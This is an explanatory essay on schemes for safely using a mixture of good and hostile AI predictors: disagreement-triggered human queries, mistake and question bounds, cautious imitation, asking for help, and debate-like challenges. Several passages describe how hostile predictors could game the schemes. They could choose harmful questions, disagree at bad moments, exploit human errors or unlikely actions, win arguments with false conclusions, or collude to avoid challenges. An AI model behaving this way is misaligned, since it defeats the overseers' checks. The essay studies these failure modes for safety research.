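If a trustworthy person can answer some of the questions, the decision maker has to choose which ones to send them. Paul Christiano's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, where a person has time to answer one of them and a single unacceptable answer makes it a bad day. Sending a random question each day could allow a million bad days. If the system has an explicit set of candidate predictors and at least one in 1,000 is good enough, sending the question they disagree about most limits the bad days to 1,000.

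Jessica Taylor, who also proposed quantilizing, saw a danger in letting disagreement select the question. A hostile predictor could disagree on purpose about some bizarre question, and putting that question to a person might itself do harm. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, the system takes the questions in the order they arrive and finishes each before seeing the next:

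1. Get an answer from every predictor that has done well so far.
2. If the answers roughly agree, use that answer.
3. If they don't, ask the human, use the human's answer, and score every predictor against it.

One good predictor is enough, however many hostile ones there are. The good predictor keeps its good record, so the system never uses an answer that this predictor clearly disagrees with. Under majority rule, by contrast, nine hostile predictors can outvote a good one, and a random draw would usually pick a hostile one.

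Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) prove in *Knows What It Knows* that a system with $n$ predictors can avoid all mistakes by asking at most $n-1$ questions, if answers are clear-cut and one predictor is always right. The system asks for the correct answer whenever the remaining predictors disagree, then drops every predictor that was wrong. Each disagreement removes at least one, so ten predictors require at most nine questions. Following the majority of the remaining predictors instead requires no questions, but with ten predictors it can lead to three mistakes.

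Noise greatly increases the number of questions needed, because one surprising outcome no longer shows which predictor was wrong. Suppose two predictors give probabilities, and one of them is accurate. To be 95 percent sure of staying within 0.1 of the true probability, Li and colleagues' formula allows for about 3,300 questions. For $k$ predictors and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number grows roughly as $k\ln k/\varepsilon^2$. *reliable prediction* adds that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything much richer than a small set of experts or simple linear formulas.

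When a mistake is acceptable, allowing even one can avoid a great many questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives bounds on this trade-off for clear-cut answers. The bounds for 1,000 predictors, one of which is always right, are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
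| 9 | 0 |

The system can limit its questions by asking only when the minority is large. Suppose it follows the majority whenever fewer than 32 predictors dissent. Each question then removes at least 32 predictors, so it can't ask many. If it makes a mistake, fewer than 32 predictors remain, and 30 more questions are enough to find the right one. But the system has to learn the right answer in every round, including those in which it didn't ask. And if the first mistake is fatal, it has to be ready to ask 999 times.

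### Bad timing and bad checks

A hostile predictor can't choose the question under Taylor's scheme, but it can wait for a bad moment to disagree. A self-driving car, for example, may not have time to consult anyone. Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and settling disagreements in advance. The search for these questions has to be weak, because a powerful search could again turn up questions that a hostile predictor had helped to shape. Randomizing never makes the decision maker wait, which helps when a late answer is worse than a slightly risky one.

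The human can also be wrong. Taylor's predictors are meant to predict what the human would say, so a good one predicts the human's mistakes too. It isn't removed for them, but the system repeats them. If the predictors are meant to give the correct answer instead, one wrong check can remove the only good predictor. If the human errs 1 percent of the time, the chance of this happening over nine checks is about 9 percent, and it is higher if hostile predictors can predict which questions the human gets wrong.

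The scheme fails without warning when no predictor is good. If all the predictors make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement triggers no check. Li and colleagues leave the case where no candidate is right as an open problem.

A later method combines the veto with a random choice. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), an AI imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a set of the most plausible models of what the human would do. The AI's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and it asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose three models assign braking probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and swerving probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The AI brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If any model in the set assigns swerving a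 probability of zero, the AI never swerves without asking.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls this imitator intractable, meaning nobody could compute it in practice. It also explains that averaging the models is less safe, because the average gives some probability to any action that even one model allows, and an AI optimizing for reward can exploit such unlikely possibilities.

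### Asking when one mistake is fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks for help at a rate that falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its human mentor would always have avoided one. The learner can face too many unfamiliar situations to ask about them all, and help with one may teach it nothing about the next.

The rate of asking and the risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own can both shrink to zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

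The method that achieves this also randomizes. The learner runs a version of multiplicative weights over possible descriptions of the mentor's behaviour and usually draws one at random to propose an action. It asks for help if the situation is too unlike every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take that action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. Multiplicative weights keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same division between familiar and unfamiliar situations.

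The bound on the learner's extra risk over $T$ rounds shrinks slowly, as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, after 10,000 rounds the bound is about 5 percent with about 2,200 requests for help if $n = 1$, and about 64 percent with about 8,000 requests if $n = 10$. The mentor must also be safe, because the guarantee only compares the learner with the mentor.

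### Letting the sources challenge each other

*Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an older proposal by Christiano, has the sources look for each other's bad suggestions. He imagines ten programs with human-level abilities, of which perhaps one or two are helpful and the rest may be malicious. Each starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on computing power. Any program can propose an action and claim that the user would approve of it, and any other can challenge the claim. If no challenge succeeds, the user takes the action and pays the proposer. If a challenge succeeds, the user drops the action and pays the challenger at the proposer's expense.

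As in Taylor's scheme, one helpful program may be enough to stop a bad action. It has to win the argument, but it doesn't need a better track record or more support than the others. The user judges these arguments, which may be frequent, complicated and between parties much cleverer than she is. Christiano suggests having the programs bet points on what she would conclude if she heard their full arguments, so that she can concentrate on the claims where they disagree most.

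Christiano doesn't know whether the proposal would work, and guesses that it would if and only if the arguments did. If they did, malicious programs that interfered with helpful ones would tend to lose points to them. But the same transfers would reward the malicious programs if the user could be talked into a false conclusion. Christiano also considers a crowd with no helpful members, in which every program acts only to gain points. Collusion is then a serious concern, because programs that agree not to challenge each other could all get their proposals through.
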